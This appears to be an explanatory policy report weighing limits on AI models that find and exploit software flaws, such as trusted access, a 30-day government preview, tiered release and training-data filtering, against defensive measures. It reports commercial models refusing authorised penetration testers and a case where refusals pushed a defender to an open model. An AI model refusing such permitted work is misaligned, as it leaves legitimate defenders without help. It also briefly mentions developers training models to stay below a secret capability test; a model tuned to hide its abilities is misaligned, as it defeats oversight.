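GLM-5.3 weakened that case by succeeding in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's browser test. If an attacker has ten suitable bugs and each gives an independent 12% chance of a working exploit, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%. A model that succeeds half the time would raise this to 99.9%, so losing access to the stronger model lowers the attacker's chance by 28 percentage points. The real difference is probably larger, because a weaker model tends to fail on the same protections every time.

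A defender who wants to remove as many flaws as possible loses more. In DeepBinary, switching from GPT-6 Sol to the best open-weight model would cut the number of bugs found by 84%.

The effect of a ban depends on the task. An attacker with a single bug would have a 50% chance of success with the stronger model and 12% with the weaker one, so a ban would cut the chance by about three-quarters. A defender who only needs to patch a list of confirmed flaws might lose almost nothing, if the patching benchmark is a good guide.

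Attackers may also get in without building an exploit. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches and by using stolen or guessed credentials in 22%. Restricting a model that writes exploits does little to stop a criminal who can log in with someone else's password.

### Who can build a good harness?

A ban hurts people most when they can't use tools to make up for the lost model. In the October harness study, a better prompt and a call graph helped the weaker models far more than GPT-5.5. A strong model with a short prompt is therefore especially useful to people who lack the skill to build a harness, such as volunteer maintainers or inexperienced criminals. Expert teams, whether attackers or defenders, can recover more of the lost capability.

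Building a harness for difficult targets takes money and expertise. DeepBinary's researchers wrote 31,200 lines of Python to run the agents, virtual machines and judging. Preparation was also a large part of the cost when Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. A browser maker or an intelligence agency can afford this more easily than a small software project. Published harnesses reduce the difference, but they help attackers too, and somebody still has to adapt them to each program.

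Owners of closed software have an advantage over attackers because they have the source code, the original names of functions and data, and tests that show how the program should behave. Sol found 37% fewer bugs when only the symbols were removed, and in XBOW's tests Mythos Preview gained more from source code than Opus 4.6 did. A software company examining its own code could therefore lose more from a ban than an attacker using the same model on the finished product. Open-source maintainers don't have this advantage, since attackers can read the same code.

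XBOW's *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* points out that defenders' harnesses also have to prevent damage. A hospital testing its own network can't let an agent crash a live system, whereas a criminal may not care. Stronger models are not always better at this. When XBOW asked models whether commands were safe to run on a customer's website, Mythos Preview judged 77.8% correctly and Opus 4.6 judged 81.2% correctly. The much smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1%, with instructions that XBOW had tuned for it.

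## Which limits short of a ban have been proposed?

A ban takes a model away from both attackers and defenders. Most alternatives try to treat the two groups differently, by vetting users or by controlling what developers publish. Others make software harder to attack without restricting the models.

### Trusted access

Trusted access restricts everyone the developer hasn't vetted. OpenAI lets users apply and checks their identity, while Anthropic invited about 200 organisations to use Claude Mythos Preview. A volunteer who maintains a small software library could get access through OpenAI's system, but so could a criminal with a stolen identity. A criminal would find it harder to get onto an invitation list, but such a list also excludes nearly everyone else.

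Nobody has measured whether either approach reduces misuse, so Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for access controls on models as weak. The effect would be hard to measure because criminals who are turned away don't report it.

In an interview with Help Net Security, Jaya Baloo of AISLE rejects the case for such controls. As she describes it, a strong model lets a novice use years of expertise that elite state hackers already have, so a restriction is meant to stop the number of capable attackers from growing. She objects that defenders need the same skills, since they can't judge how urgent a flaw is without understanding how someone would attack it. She also thinks policymakers wrongly assume that attackers and defenders start from equal positions. A hospital's security team, unlike an attacker, has to get a new tool through budgeting and procurement.

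Her warning that gating widens the gap between rich and poor organisations applies most clearly to invitation lists. A developer could reduce the problem by vetting a security company or hospital association that serves hundreds of small organisations. The June 2026 executive order on AI moves in this direction by telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. These organisations would still need someone who knew how to use the tools.

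The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that commercial models regularly refuse to help professional testers test a client's defences, even when the tester has a contract and written permission. The firm favours tiered access with real accountability over a choice between unrestricted local models and heavily restricted commercial ones.

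It also points out that trusted access doesn't limit what a developer does with its own model. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, while Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 because commercial models refused to help. According to Uren, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days.

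### Thirty days for the government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers of these models can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and to choose those partners with officials. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

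The government was already testing models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models available for this testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements too. The order mainly added a role for the NSA and gave the government a say over who gets a model early.

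An early preview lets agencies repair their own systems first, but it may leave other defenders with less time. If a comparable open-weight model is going to appear on a certain date, each day that the preview delays the trusted partners shortens their head start. A 30-day delay would take up about a fifth of a five-month head start. The loss would be smaller if the developer offered the preview while it was still finishing the model.

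Outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works because the White House has kept it secret. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported in August that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). There is a reasonable case for keeping the test secret, since developers could train a model to stay just below a known threshold. That reasoning doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing partners, which a small security company needs to know to prepare an application.

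Critics also doubt that the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls it voluntary "in name only". The order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block one without a statutory basis. But a company may comply even if it would win in court, because the administration has other ways to apply pressure, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 to such pressure.

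The James Madison Institute fears that if the government can block models before release, later administrations will use that power as a political tool. It suggests instead that developers voluntarily share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which would give agencies advance warning without giving officials a say over who else gets the model.

The framework does not cover open-weight models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It therefore leaves out the releases that developers can't reverse. Including them would have had little effect on GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, because their Chinese developers could have declined to take part.

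### Access for allies

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren argued that the United States gains when its allies can find and fix flaws, because American forces rely on allied infrastructure. Allied governments and utilities could join the same trusted-access programmes as American ones. This already happens to some extent. Anthropic's June invitations went to organisations in more than 15 countries, and Britain's AISI tests American models with their safeguards off. Conner notes that it is unclear whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing covered models with foreign governments.

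Each new partner gives outsiders another way they might gain access. White House officials reportedly suspected this had happened with Mythos. But a partner who uses a hosted model never receives the weights, and the developer can close a compromised account. Allies without access may also turn to Chinese open-weight models. Sharing access plausibly improves security, but there are no figures on how many flaws foreign partners have fixed.

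### Anthropic's proposals for open models

In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it, and *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company to decline to sign. Dario Amodei responded on 27 July by stating Anthropic's position.

Amodei opposes a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, because legitimate American businesses are not the people likely to misuse a model. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States, whether or not it publishes them. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, and considers open-weight models riskier in both cases because nobody can monitor or withdraw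 them.

He proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

He disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it at least as likely that it helps attackers more. He gives an example from biology, where a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The imbalance is smaller in software, where a maintainer can sometimes publish a fix within days, though it may take months to reach most machines.

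Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to gain from closer scrutiny of their open competitors. David Sacks and other critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that large companies use safety rules to keep out smaller ones. Uren repeats a claim by someone close to the administration that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months, but doesn't name the labs.

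Amodei answers that Anthropic has never called for such a ban. He accepts that banning American companies from using these models would protect AI developers from competition, but says this has never been his goal. His tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models. Mishcon de Reya thinks a capability threshold with exemptions is the right structure, but says a rich company can bear the costs more easily than a small open-source team. It also thinks AI companies shouldn't set the threshold alone. Even with a fair threshold, controls on chips and distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the security argument wrong, but it is a good reason for someone who doesn't sell AI models to check it.

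Action against distillation may achieve less than Amodei hopes. He believes distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. But according to Uren, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. Ball's opinion carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed that it could.

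The July statement doesn't specify what would happen to a model that failed mandatory testing. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* reports that in June Amodei wanted governments to be able to block models that failed safety audits. For an open-weight model, that would amount to a ban on one release, though other open-weight models could still come out. Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to work and that China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China has an interest in preventing them. Cooperation on cyberattacks looks harder, since governments carry out such attacks themselves.

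### Tiered release and tests of altered models

Özcan and colleagues want developers to decide how openly to release a model according to evidence of its safety. They complain that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights, because the remaining risk is acceptable even if others alter the model.
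- **Yellow:** the developer releases the model in stages, or only to approved users, while it assesses the risk.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

Testing an open-weight model only as released gives a minimum estimate of what attackers could do with it, because they can train it further, just as Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further to make GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that testers train the model for harmful tasks themselves before release and compare the result with tools that attackers already have.

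That comparison can become too lenient if each new release only has to be close to the last one. Suppose the rules allow a model to score up to 10% higher on a hacking test than the best open-weight model already available. After eight releases at that limit, the permitted score would have more than doubled. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also periodically review the total increase.

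Tiered release preserves many of the benefits for defenders, since approved researchers and security teams can study the model early. But developers mostly judge their own models and can move to full release whenever they like. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3's staged release as an example of good practice, but the preview for security partners lasted only two weeks. Outside auditors with full access to the weights could make the decision to release more credible, though they would also need the power to delay the release.

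The framework also makes the acceptable level of risk depend on how well society can withstand attacks. A developer could apply this by waiting to release its model until most users had installed patches for the flaws it found. But users install patches so slowly that a competitor would probably release an equally capable model first.

### Leaving hacking out of the training data

A developer could try to publish a model that never learned to hack, by removing relevant text from its training data. This protection should last longer than training a model to refuse, because users would have no hidden knowledge to unlock. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist harmful retraining much better than models made safe after training. Some methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples.

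Filtering training data has worked best in biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about dangerous biological topics. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering did not work in a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

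Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can remove offensive hacking skills without removing defensive ones. The photograph library described earlier shows why this is difficult. Recognising the faulty multiplication requires knowing how programs reserve memory and what happens when a number gets too large. A programmer needs the same knowledge to write the library correctly or repair it, so a filter that removed all of that knowledge from a model would leave defenders with a worse coding assistant.

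Attackers could also put back some of the knowledge that filtering removes. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, such as a hacking manual. An attacker with enough computing power could presumably also have the model practise finding vulnerabilities, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

Another approach, which may work better, is to train selected abilities into a separate module that developers can leave out of the published model. If this worked for hacking, a developer could publish the general model and offer the module to vetted defenders. Researchers have so far demonstrated the technique only at small scale.

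### Measures that restrict nobody

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed responses to AI vulnerability research. They call evidence strong if the measure improved security in widespread use, someone confirmed the result, and a company selling the measure was not the only source. Evidence is moderate if it includes a measured result on real software that doesn't come only from the seller, and weak otherwise.

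| Evidence | Measures |
|---|---|
| Strong | Memory-safe programming languages |
| Moderate | Removing code that attackers can reach; scanning one's own code; AI-written patches with human review; automatic updates of borrowed code; updates by default; separating the parts of a program |
| Weak | AI-assisted mathematical proofs of correctness; requiring proof with each vulnerability report; automatic checks of patches; giving users only the access they need; isolating systems that can't be patched; running several independently written versions; AI-assisted intrusion detection; access controls on models |

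A measure with weak evidence may still work. Official advice recommends several of these measures, such as isolating old systems, but no one has measured their effect. None of the studies, including those behind the strong and moderate grades, tested a measure against an AI attacker.

**Secure design** has the best support. A memory-safe language stops a program from writing outside the memory it has reserved. In such a language, the photograph library might still calculate the wrong size, but it would stop with an error instead of overwriting neighbouring data. Memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in Google's Android in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, after Google adopted these languages for new code. Using them for new code does not fix old code, and AI models have so far converted programs of only a few thousand lines from C to Rust, a memory-safe language.

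Maintainers can still make older programs harder to attack by removing code that users don't need. In one study, tailoring an operating system's core to its purpose removed 50% to 85% of the code exposed to attack. Maintainers can also separate a program's parts so that a break-in through one does not reach the others. These changes take engineering time, which small projects may not have, but they protect even against flaws nobody has found.

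**Paying for repairs** would help with that shortage. Lbath and colleagues advise funders to spend more on reviewing reports and writing patches than on finding further flaws. They didn't assess such payments, so the evidence is indirect. Maintainers left most bulk reports unfixed, while companies that scanned their own code fixed many more flaws. Baloo adds that curl's maintainer announced a month's break from reviewing vulnerability reports to return to development. Funders could pay existing maintainers for work they now do unpaid, though money can't instantly produce more people who know the code.

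The June order only partly follows this logic. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning and prioritise patches, which could stop several teams from reporting the same flaw to a maintainer. But it directs officials to look for grant money for applicants developing AI vulnerability detection, not for people who fix the flaws.

**Shortening the patch gap** helps even when an attacker has a strong model. In a study cited by Lbath and colleagues, software projects accepted 65% of automatic security updates to the outside code they used, and only 3% of the updates broke the program's build. Untested updates can disrupt a hospital or factory, which is the usual objection to faster patching. Organisations can test updates first and isolate machines that can't take them, though the evidence that isolation works is weak. Linux maintainers ask people to treat any bug found with a language model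 as already public, presumably because someone else can find it the same way.

**Ready-made harnesses** could give small organisations some of what trusted access gives large ones. A public body could maintain a simple scanner like the one in HoF-Bench, pay for inexpensive models to run in it and help interpret the results. Attackers could use it too, and careless users might send maintainers even more false reports. False reports would be less likely if the service were limited to people scanning their own code, required a working test for each finding and suggested a fix. For a hospital that mostly buys its software, automatic updates would probably do more good than a scanner.

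### The options compared

The last column assumes that a developer in another country publishes weights as capable as the restricted model.

| Option | Who is restricted | What defenders keep | Evidence that it helps | After equally capable weights appear abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | Everyone not vetted | The strongest model, if they are admitted | Weak: no measured effect on misuse | Restriction no longer works; vetted users keep a well-supported service |
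| Early government access | Everyone else, for up to 30 days | Agencies get a head start, partners may lose time | None published | Head start ends, but completed repairs remain |
| Access for allies | Users outside the allied programmes | Access for foreign maintainers and utilities | Plausible, unmeasured | Allies can use the foreign model instead |
| Chip and distillation controls | Mainly Chinese developers | All existing models | Disputed, especially for distillation | Too late for that model, but may slow the next |
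| Tests before release | Developers of highly capable models | Models that pass, and warning of what is coming | Useful for measuring risk; effect on attacks unknown | Can't stop that model without foreign cooperation |
| Tiered release | The public, until full release | Early access for approved researchers | Few examples, with short delays | Restriction no longer works |
| Filtered training data | Users who want the missing skills | A general model, perhaps with weaker security skills | Promising in biology, uncertain for hacking | Attackers use the unfiltered model |
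| Paying for repairs | Nobody | Everything | Indirect | Still works |
| Shorter patch gap | Nobody | Everything | Moderate for automatic updates | Still works, and becomes more urgent |
| Secure design | Nobody | Everything | Strong for memory-safe languages, moderate for two other methods | Still works |
| Ready-made harnesses | Nobody | Everything, plus cheap scanning | Good on known flaws, little from small organisations | Still works, and can use the new model |
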